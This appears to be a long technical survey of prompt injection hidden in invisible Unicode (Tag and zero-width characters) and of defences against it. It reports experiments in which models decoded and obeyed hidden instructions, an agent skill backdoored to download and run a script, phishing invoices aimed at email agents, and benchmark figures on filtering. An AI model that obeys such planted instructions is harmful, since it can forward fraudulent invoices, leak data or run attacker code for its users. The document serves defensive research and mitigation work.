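Graves (2026) ran such a test in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. The title refers to the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines, reversed because here the machine can detect something that people can't.

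Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a correct visible answer and a different hidden one. A typical hidden instruction told the model to reply with a particular word. He used two encodings, Tag characters and a code built from two zero-width characters, and gave the models four levels of help:

1. No hint that the text contained anything hidden.
2. A note in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, that certain invisible characters were present and held an instruction.
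3. A full explanation of the encoding in the system prompt.
4. The same explanation, with a hidden instruction that also told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

Each question had nine versions, including a control with no hidden text, for a total of 270 cases. Graves ran them at least three times on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliant if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

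In the table below, the first two columns of figures are averages over both encodings and all four levels of help. The last two give each encoding separately, averaged over runs with and without the tool.

| Model | Tool off | Tool on | Tag text | Zero-width text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
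| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Access to Python raised compliance for every model. Sonnet's rate rose the most, by about 54 percentage points. Haiku and GPT-5.2 almost never complied without the tool, but reached 49.2% and 20.6% with it. Models that complied usually wrote a program to convert the invisible characters into letters. The tool helped because this conversion takes only a line or two of code, while reading the characters unaided is a hard pattern-recognition task.

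Without hints, the tool made little difference. Models complied in at most 1.1% of cases without it and between 0% and 11% with it. With both the tool and a hint, Opus followed the hidden instruction in Tag text every time. The 71.2% for Sonnet therefore averages very different cases and does not estimate how often a hidden sentence on a web page would take over an agent.

Graves accepts that an attacker who controls only a web page or an email cannot write to the system prompt, and that explaining the encoding in visible text would stop the attack from being hidden. He argues that hints could still reach a model through material that outsiders write and developers include, such as tool descriptions. For ordinary documents, the relevant figures are those measured without hints. At the upper end, even these are too high for an agent that reads thousands of pages, because an attacker can plant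 the same text on many of them.

#### Some weaknesses in the comparison

Graves concludes that Anthropic's models comply more often with Tag text and OpenAI's with zero-width text. The result for OpenAI's models is clear, but the one for Anthropic's holds only for Opus and Sonnet, because Haiku complied slightly more often with zero-width text.

OpenAI's near-zero result on Tag text also has more than one possible cause. Graves suspects the tokenizer and notes that anyone could check by inspecting its vocabulary. The characters may also never have reached the model. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* that a few unnamed vendors had fixed the problem in their APIs, the interfaces through which developers send text to a model. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 decoded zero-width text about 70% of the time, so it could do this kind of decoding when it received the characters.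 The 0.1% result on Tag text would be the same whether the model never received the characters or could not read them.

Graves reports that adversarial wording made Sonnet more compliant, but the rise is probably an effect of decoding hints. Adding "ignore all previous instructions" lowered compliance for Opus and GPT-5.2 but raised it for Sonnet, from 43.7% to 59.6%, which Graves suggests may be because forceful phrasing triggers a stronger response. However, every adversarial case came with full decoding rules, while the average for harmless instructions includes cases without hints, in which models hardly ever complied. If the groups were about equal in size, Sonnet followed at least 62% of the harmless instructions that came with a hint.

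The automatic grading was also crude. It would count an output as compliance if it quoted the hidden word while refusing to obey it and never answered the question, but not if it gave both answers. On control questions with nothing hidden, accuracy was between 62% and 90%, and Graves attributes much of the shortfall to long-winded answers that were graded incorrectly.

None of this undermines the main result, because a jump from 0.8% to 49.2% is far larger than any plausible grading error. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which could score higher if they decode better or lower if they are better at refusing. Rehberger expected decoding to become more reliable as models improved, and reported that some could already handle such encodings without a tool.

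### What the vendors did

In August 2024 Rehberger showed that invisible instructions could reach Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and that personal data could then be sent out through hyperlinks with hidden contents. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* cites a news report of 27 August 2024 that Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Copilot resisted Tag text in a 2025 test, and by September 2026 Microsoft was telling others to strip Tag characters from email before searching it.

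FireTail, a company that sells AI security, tested Tag text on six assistants, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. In January 2026, FireTail tried a related method that hides text behind an emoji, which it described in *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026).

| Assistant | Tag text, 2025 | Text hidden behind an emoji, January 2026 |
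|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Affected | Affected |
| Grok | Affected | Affected on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Affected | Not affected |
| ChatGPT | Not affected | Not affected |
| Claude | Not affected | Not affected |
| Microsoft Copilot | Not affected | Not listed |
| Meta's assistant | Not listed | Not affected |

Claude resisted Tag text in FireTail's test, but Claude models followed it in Graves's. The hints and the Python tool explain some of the difference. The rest may be because Graves used the API and FireTail tested finished products. BeyondMachines says the unaffected products escape or remove Tag characters. If Anthropic removed them in its app but not in its API, a company that built an assistant on the API would have had to filter them out itself.

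#### Google and "social engineering"

FireTail reported its findings on Gemini to Google on 18 September 2025, but Google declined to treat them as a security bug. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the company said the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning the manipulation of a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* interpreted this as making the user responsible.

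This argument has some merit, since an invitation can also contain visible lies and Google's users would still need to judge whether to trust it. But looking carefully, which is the defence against social engineering, does not help here. FireTail's researcher Viktor Markopoulos sent a calendar invitation titled "Meeting", which Gemini read as "Meeting. It is optional." Other invitations changed the description or made the organiser appear to be someone else. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* explains that the user sees a normal title when opening the event and hears the altered version from the assistant. Gemini processed the event even if the user had not accepted it.

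Google's argument is even weaker when the assistant can act. BeyondMachines describes a hidden command in an email that could make a connected Gemini search the inbox for sensitive items without any decision by the person being attacked. The fix would also disrupt little, since the only legitimate uses it could affect are a few flags. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, advised companies to stop Gemini from reading employees' mail and calendars automatically until Google acted. Four months after the report, FireTail's emoji test still worked on Gemini, but that test uses a different method, so it doesn't show whether Google had started filtering Tag characters by then.

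#### Advice for people who build on models

Other vendors mostly published advice. Robust Intelligence (2024), a start-up that Cisco later bought, first posted Cisco's advice on 12 March 2024. It provided a few lines of Python that delete the whole Tag range, and a detection rule for YARA, a program that searches files for patterns. It warned that deleting Tag characters does not stop other ways of disguising text, and recommended a commercial product that checks a model's input as it arrives. Cisco and Trend Micro both now sell that kind of product. In Trend Micro's test, its own filter cut the success rate to zero on all seven models, but any filter that recognizes Tag characters should do the same.

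AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives more detailed instructions in *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. It puts the filter in the customer's application, where a small program cleans text before the model receives it. Customers of Bedrock, its service for hosted models, can instead add a rule to the Guardrails feature. The rule blocks any prompt or response that contains Tag characters instead of cleaning it, so one Scottish flag emoji could stop an entire email from reaching the assistant. AWS tells customers to test the rule on their normal traffic first.

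### What a filter has to get right

NFKC normalization leaves Tag characters unchanged, even though it turns full-width letters into plain ones. It replaces a character only if Unicode's data gives an equivalent, and the Unicode Consortium's code chart lists none for the Tag letters, which match ASCII only in their names and order. An equivalent would have defeated their original purpose of invisibly labeling a text's language, because normalization would have turned a French label into the visible letters "fr" in the middle of a sentence.

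So the filter has to delete them explicitly, and AWS found that a commonly recommended Java filter can fail to do this. Java stores each Tag character as a pair of surrogates. In deliberately malformed text, a complete Tag character can sit between two unpaired surrogates. When the filter deletes that character, the two surrogates become adjacent and form a new Tag character, which a single pass leaves in the output. AWS's version repeats the deletion until the text stops changing and also removes unpaired surrogates. Python treats each Tag character as a single unit, so one pass is enough, but AWS deletes unpaired surrogates there too because some models can combine adjacent ones themselves.

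The corrected Java sample has a side effect that AWS does not mention. To find stray surrogate halves, it checks only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes complete characters whose last 16 bits match a surrogate. These include all of SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and some rare Chinese characters. Most English-language services would never notice, but a service that handles historical Chinese texts or unusual names might lose characters with no error message.

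#### The flags

Deleting every Tag character turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into the same plain black flag. AWS regards this as a minor limitation, and for most businesses it is. But for a model that summarizes football results, a message with two of these flags and a score would no longer show who won. Other emoji survive because the joiners and variation selectors they use are outside the Tag range.

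Counting Tag characters is a poor substitute for recognizing the flag emoji that contain them. Cisco's YARA rule matches files with more than ten Tag characters, on the assumption that a real instruction would be longer. The flag of England contains six, five for its region code and one that ends the sequence, so a message with two of these flags triggers the rule.

The emoji standard gives a developer a better test. A Tag sequence is a valid flag only if it meets all of these conditions:

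- It starts with a black flag emoji.
- Only Tag digits and lowercase Tag letters follow.
- It ends with the character called CANCEL TAG.
- The letters and digits spell a region on Unicode's list.
- The whole sequence is no longer than 32 code points.

California and Normandy pass this test, but the Unicode Consortium recommends only the three British flags for general use. A filter can therefore keep those three exact sequences and delete every other Tag character. Microsoft's search of incoming mail made the same three exceptions. This rule is much easier to write than one for zero-width characters or variation selectors, which have legitimate uses in whole languages and hundreds of emoji.

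Displaying hidden text is another option. The standard recommends that software which supports flags should show an invalid sequence with a symbol for a missing emoji. That would help a person who reads a document before giving it to an assistant, but it would not protect an agent that fetches the document by itself.

### Application, API or tokenizer

Graves considers the tokenizer the most robust place for a filter, because a model cannot act on characters it never receives. All text passes through the tokenizer, including tool results that an application developer forgot to clean. If an open-weight model's tokenizer had a built-in filter, everyone who downloaded the model would also get the filter. But anyone who runs such a model can replace the tokenizer, and application developers cannot control what a built-in filter deletes.

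A filter in the API covers nearly as much, and the provider can update it without changing the model if researchers find more invisible characters that models can read. It would have protected Amazon's customers in Trend Micro's test, where Tag text reached all seven models. However, it also affects people with a good reason to send the characters. If a developer asks an assistant whether a suspicious file contains hidden text, and the API has silently deleted the Tag characters, the assistant examines a clean copy and reports that nothing is there. A short visible note of how many characters the filter removed would avoid this false assurance and preserve the evidence.

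The application's developer has the most information, including whether flag emoji matter, which sources are untrustworthy, and where to keep the original text for later inspection. The developer also has the most inputs to cover and could miss one, since user prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may all arrive by different routes. Rehberger advised from the start that applications filter the model's responses as well as its input, because a model can write Tag characters into a link or a reply. Some publishing software does part of this filtering before any AI is involved. The Language Log post reported that WordPress, which runs many websites, seemed to remove Tag characters from the text it stored.

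It makes sense for providers to remove Tag characters by default, except those used in the three flags, and to offer an option for developers who need the raw text. Application developers would then need their own filter mainly for output and for models whose providers don't filter. They should not assume that a provider filters, because this can differ between a company's app and its API. Rehberger recommends automated tests to confirm that an application's protection works, and these would also detect changes in a provider's filtering.

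Filtering the model's input cannot fully protect an agent with a code tool. The agent's program may open a file directly, decode the hidden text and print it as ordinary letters, which pass through every Tag filter. Graves suggests flagging programs that convert invisible characters into text, but this would also flag harmless programs, since text-processing code often converts between characters and numbers. Once printed in plain letters, the instruction is ordinary prompt injection, and the agent's other safeguards have to stop it.

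## Hidden text in agent skills, tool descriptions and email

An agent reads much more text than its user types. Some of it, such as tool descriptions, arrives before the user has asked for anything, and the rest comes in as the agent opens files, reads mail and runs programs. People check some of this text by reading it on a screen, but they miss instructions written in Tag characters, which are invisible there. In 2026 Johann Rehberger demonstrated this attack with the instruction files that extend coding agents, and fraudsters tried it on the email assistants of finance departments.

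### How outside text reaches an agent

An agent that works through a command line reads whatever its commands return. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, all of which such an agent encounters in ordinary work. They tested 19 models on 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, combined with 56 attacks. The attacks were designed to steal credentials, corrupt data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or bring in untrusted software.

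On average, the agents acted on the planted instruction in 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, and in 15.4% according to automatic checks. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs, so users cannot count on an agent to stop and object. The planted text was either plain or garbled by an optimization program, so the figures measure how exposed these routes are. Invisible characters would add another problem, because a person inspecting the files would find nothing.

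An agent skill is a folder of instructions for a particular task, such as reviewing code for security flaws. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and it has since become an open standard, according to Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*. The agent's software puts every installed skill's name and description into the system prompt from the start, but loads the full instructions only when the agent uses the skill.

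Tool descriptions also come from outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent's software connect to servers offering tools, for example to search a database or create a calendar entry. Each server supplies its tools' names and descriptions, and may add annotations about how a tool behaves. The 25 November specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires client software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

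Graves feared that decoding hints could reach a model through tool descriptions, and skill descriptions are another such route. Rehberger got an agent to call tools using only text in a skill's description, although he found this less reliable than putting the text in the skill's main instructions.

### What a reviewer approves

A person can stop a harmful instruction before it reaches an agent, for instance by reading a skill before installing it. But the reviewer sees only glyphs, while the agent receives the file's code points as tokens. Suppose a skill has forty visible lines, and one of them ends with a sentence in invisible Tag characters. The reviewer sees forty harmless lines and approves the file, and the software then loads all of it, including the hidden sentence. Closer reading would not help, nor would a second reviewer with the same kind of screen.

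Comparing the file with an earlier version gives a better clue. Comparison programs work on the stored text, so they would mark the altered line as changed even though both versions look the same. This only helps if the reviewer has an earlier version and wonders why an apparently identical line has changed.

The user gets another chance to catch a hidden instruction when the agent asks permission to run a command or send a message, because by then the instruction has usually become a visible request. This check is more useful than reading the file, but many agents let users switch it off. An agent that only summarizes a document may also never ask permission, so a false sentence in the summary would reach the user without this check.

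### A backdoor in a security skill

In a demonstration, Rehberger added an invisible instruction to one line of security-best-practices, a skill from OpenAI's curated collection. When he used the altered skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent opened its reply with a phrase he had chosen, then ran a command that downloaded and executed a script from his website. The method also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

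Rehberger did not report a success rate, and he had set Claude Code to run shell commands without asking. With that setting off, the user would have seen, during a security review, a request to download and run a script, and could have refused it.

Rehberger tried again on 10 February 2026, and Claude Code consistently detected the invisible text and refused to follow it. Anthropic seemed to have changed something within the previous week, but he could not tell whether the change was a deliberate safeguard. At about the same time, he checked claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found no such protection for skills.

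Vendors had previously added protection one product at a time. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp also followed instructions in Tag characters until the company fixed it in 2025. Rehberger had also found the weakness in Google's coding agent Jules. He attributed such cases to applications being built on models that can read the characters.

Rehberger also wrote a scanner and ran it on OpenAI's collection and on OpenClaw Hub, where people share skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Most of the invisible characters it found belonged to emoji, and a few were test cases for security scanners that look for zero-width characters. None looked malicious or formed instructions. People had recently discovered a good deal of malware in OpenClaw Hub's skills, so attackers were active there but apparently didn't need invisible text. The scan covered only two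 collections, at a single point in time.

Some skills never reach a human reviewer. Embrace The Red points out that an agent that can create files can write a new skill and make it available to itself or to other agents on the same computer. If a hidden instruction leads an agent to do this, a check at installation will not catch the new skill.

### An invoice with a second reader

In June 2026, Scholten and Filar of Sublime Security, an email security company, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections they saw in real email attacks tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious message as harmless. By October, some attackers were also targeting assistants that manage a person's mail. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda had found phishing emails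 designed to manipulate both the recipient and an AI assistant.

Sublime Security detected an invoice fraud of this kind on 22 October. Its report, "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents", is dated 26 October in the research list on Sublime's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the fraud in detail.

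The visible text of the emails was a familiar fraud. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the targeted company and passed on an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity firm, with a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers, and a made-up chain of earlier replies suggested that the invoice was already under discussion.

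The hidden text told an email agent to forward the message, with its PDF unchanged, to an address that appeared to be the company's accounts payable department. The sender had concealed this instruction with invisible formatting and Tag characters. If an agent had obeyed, accounts payable could have received the fraudulent invoice from the controller's own mailbox, even if the controller had never opened the email.

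Trent stresses that the attackers needed the agent only to forward an email, which assistants and their users do all the time, not to make a payment or leak a secret. A safeguard that looks for obviously dangerous actions could easily let that through.

Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and others recognized the injection and recommended reporting the email. The models that never mentioned the text may have ignored it or never received the characters. Trent mentions no agent that forwarded the invoice, so the campaign shows that criminals are trying this method but not that it has made them any money.

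Sublime's filter relied on five signals. Two were forms of concealment, the hidden instruction in the email's formatting code and the Tag characters. The other three were a suspicious financial request from an untrusted sender, signs of impersonation by a first-time sender, and the fabricated thread. Those three would have counted against the email even without hidden text. As in the loan phishing that Microsoft studied, attackers could change the characters more easily than the fraud.

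Trent recommends keeping payments and changes to bank details under human control, with a phone call to verify them. He also suggests connecting the agent to a test mailbox, sending it harmless messages that contain known injection patterns, and confirming that it forwards nothing. This test is especially useful because it covers the whole route from mail server to action, including any filter the company only assumes is there.

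### A benchmark of cleaning

MITRE added *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) to its catalogue of attack techniques in April. The entry lists hidden prompt injections in emails and documents among the uses of invisible Unicode and describes the technique as hard to prevent. Its description of GlassWorm repeats the mistaken private-use label from Aikido's reports.

Cleaning can still block a large share of attacks. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much it helps in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives the best ones to a language model. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and put instructions in five places: web page elements made invisible by formatting, elements positioned off the screen, alternative text, ARIA labels, and text containing zero-width characters. Alternative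 text describes images and ARIA labels describe buttons and other elements, both mainly for people who use screen readers. Each page had a harmless counterpart for comparison.

They tested four open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and several search programs. Their full routine has six steps:

1. A widely used program called DOMPurify removes or neutralizes hidden and off-screen parts of the page, along with attributes that could be risky, and keeps the visible text.
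2. NFKC normalization replaces variant characters with standard ones.
3. Another filter deletes control characters, including the zero-width ones.
4. For each question, a search program selects the passages that match best, normally five.
5. The prompt tells the model to answer only the user's question and not to follow instructions in the passages.
6. Every sentence of the answer must cite a passage. The model has to rewrite any sentence that doesn't.

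The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed a planted instruction. The second column covers step 1 alone, the third covers steps 2 and 3, and the last covers the whole routine.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen elements | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
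| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

HTML cleaning had almost no effect on zero-width characters, and Unicode cleaning had almost no effect on anything else, so an email like the October invoice, which combines invisible formatting with Tag characters, needs both. The better of the two results in each row averages about 10%. The further drop to 4.7% probably came from the citation rule, which makes the model tie its answer to particular passages.

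Cleaning only slightly reduced the search programs' quality and speed. Guo and Wei measured quality with the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each question 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. On a collection without attacks, HTML and Unicode cleaning together lowered the average from 0.462 to 0.450. The share of questions that the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. HTML cleaning added roughly 3% to the response time, and Unicode cleaning less than 0.5%.

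The researchers then used 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums. The models followed planted instructions for 22.7% of questions with no defences and 4.3% with all the defences. When the researchers adapted the instructions to the defences, the rates rose to 28.9% and 5.4%.

Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% used instructions in the visible text, which character filters aren't meant to remove. Another 31% used zero-width or lookalike characters inside code samples, where cleaning can miss them because software preserves code as written. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the task in the planted instruction.

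The benchmark used an automatic detector to decide whether a model had followed an instruction. The researchers checked the detector against human judgement on what they describe as 1,200 answers, but the counts they list add up to 1,400. They also credit normalization with removing common homoglyph tricks, although NFKC leaves a Cyrillic а unchanged. Tag characters were not among the five hiding places tested, so the benchmark does not show how well this routine handles them. The differences between the defences are still large enough to make their ranking believable.

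Nguyen and colleagues' tests of command-line agents also suggest that developers should not rely on a separate checker alone. Without a defence, a set of especially successful attacks worked 58.2% of the time. Safety classifiers designed for chatbots reduced this only to about 44%. Stronger instructions in the agent's own prompt reduced it to 14.3%, but made some models worse at their legitimate tasks.

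### What cleaning does to honest pages

An average over thousands of pages can hide serious damage to a few. In a water pump manual, NFKC would change a pressure limit of 10⁵ pascals to 105, the same kind of error that turned 2⁵ euros into 25. An assistant would then cite the manual for the wrong limit.

HTML cleaning may remove other useful parts. A photo of the pump's valve might have alternative text that explains which way to turn it. If the sanitizer deletes this text, a model that cannot process the photo loses that instruction. Many help pages also hide answers until the reader clicks on a question, and a program may not be able to distinguish these answers from instructions meant to stay hidden. Guo and Wei acknowledge that sanitization may cause a search to miss relevant material.

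Deleting zero-width characters also misspells some Persian and Sinhala words. Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, notes that another invisible character, U+FEFF, appears at the start of UTF-8 files, so a filter that rejects anything with an invisible character would reject some ordinary files.

A developer can avoid much of this damage by keeping separate copies of the text for search and for the model. The search index can use NFKC, so that a query for "Pay" also finds the word in full-width letters. The model can receive a less altered version in NFC, with Tag characters removed except in the three flags, and joiners kept only where Unicode's rules allow them. Any check for prompt injection has to run on the model's copy, not on the index.

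### Showing hidden text to the reviewer

Software can also make hidden characters visible without changing the text. This preserves the evidence and leaves legitimate text intact, but it works only if a person looks. GitHub's announcement of its 2025 warning about hidden text cites Pillar Security's "Rules File Backdoor". Rules files contain standing instructions for AI coding assistants, so GitHub was already responding to the kind of risk that Rehberger later demonstrated with skills. However, the warning appears on github.com, so a developer who installs a skill from the command line does not see it.

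A scanner can run wherever the file is. Rehberger's scanner lists the invisible characters in a folder and decodes any unbroken run of Tag characters, so the reviewer can read the hidden sentence. It rates long runs as most serious. Each flag emoji contains only a short run, so a message with two British flags does not get that rating, though it would trigger Cisco's rule. Rehberger had come across scanners for skills that could not detect this kind of text.

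Scanners help most before installation. Once an agent is running, the approval prompt may be the only place where a person can see what it is about to do, and that prompt can be misleading too, for example if a command contains a web address with one letter replaced by a lookalike. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* covered this trick when reporting Stenberg's warning about source code.

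Software can remedy this with an escaped display, which prints a character's code instead of its glyph. A permission prompt for contacting "pаypal" could show p[U+0430]ypal, alerting the user to the second letter. For invisible characters, the prompt could show how many there are and what they spell.

Prompts work better if they escape invisible characters and bidirectional controls, and escape a visible letter only if it comes from a different script than the rest of the word. The Cyrillic "а" in "pаypal" would then appear as a code, but a Russian accountant whose agent wants to open отчёт.pdf ("report") could still read the file's name. Escaping every character outside ASCII would turn that name into a row of codes and make prompts useless for many people. The invisible characters used in emoji and Persian text need the same exceptions as in a filter. Prompts can show suspicious web addresses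 in Punycode, as browsers do.

The approval prompt must also display the exact string the computer will execute. If the software cleans the command for display but runs the original, the user approves a different command from the one that runs. Security Arsenal provides a detection rule that looks for invisible characters in the commands that programs run on a computer. The rule can raise an alarm even when the user has turned off approval prompts.

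### Names of tools, websites and packages

Tool names, web addresses and software package names are short and have to match exactly, so strict rules do much less harm to them than to documents. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names consist only of ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, and a later draft has the same rule. Names that follow this rule cannot contain Cyrillic letters or invisible characters.

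This protection seems to be a by-product of the rule. *Specify format for tool names*, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind it, justifies the rule by the conventions of existing software and by the trouble that spaces and commas cause for programs that parse names. Companies that connect agents to MCP servers have their own rules, some of which are stricter. Users describe these in the forum threads *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs* and *Cursor incorrectly filters out MCP tool names containing dots (.) and hyphens* (Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent).

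| Rule | Permitted besides ASCII letters and digits | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Original MCP proposal | Underscore, hyphen, dot, slash | 64 |
| MCP specification, November 2025 | Underscore, hyphen, dot | 128 |
| OpenAI's API | Underscore, hyphen | 64 |
| Cursor | Underscore | Not reported |

The MCP rule for tool names is a recommendation. The check in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, part of the official Python software kit, returns whether a name is valid and a list of warnings, and the calling program decides what to do with them. OpenAI's API rejects a request with a nonconforming name, as one user found with a name of 66 characters.

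The rule does not prevent all confusion. Names are case-sensitive, and a capital I still looks like a lowercase l in many fonts. The recommendation that names be unique applies only within a server, so two servers may both offer a tool called getUser, and a prompt has to show which server's tool the agent is trying to call. The stricter rules can also cause trouble, because a client that replaced the dots in admin.tools.list with underscores could produce the name of another tool. Tool descriptions have no such limits because they are ordinary prose in any language, so they need the same treatment as a web page.

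Checks on websites and packages vary more. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of OpenClaw for banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations. According to Metere, OpenClaw lets users install community modules from npm and does not verify their signatures when it loads them. The hardened version requires any extension that needs network access to have a signed manifest and a list of the hosts it may contact. In strict mode, the extension must also have been tested.

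A list of permitted hosts stops lookalike addresses without data on confusable characters. The software compares stored code points, so an address with a Cyrillic а does not match the entry for the real site. The list is vulnerable when a person adds a host, perhaps by copying it from an email. Comparing the new host's skeleton with those of existing entries and displaying the host in escaped form would help at that point.

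A package with the correct name can still be malicious. Ten of the 56 attacks in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues target the software supply chain, for example by tampering with a package mirror, a server that holds copies of packages. An agent could request the right package from that mirror and receive the wrong software. GlassWorm's operators used stolen accounts to publish malicious code under names that users trusted. A signature check would detect the altered copy from the mirror, and would also block code published from a stolen account unless the attackers had the publisher's signing key. Metere's framework passes all 356 of its tests, which include forged signatures and attempts to contact unlisted hosts, but the tests cover only attacks that its own developer thought of.

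An agent that researches questions on the open web cannot be limited to a short list of hosts. Before each download, its developer can instead have the software run the checks that Chrome uses for its address bar and lookalike warning page, and ask the user about any near match.
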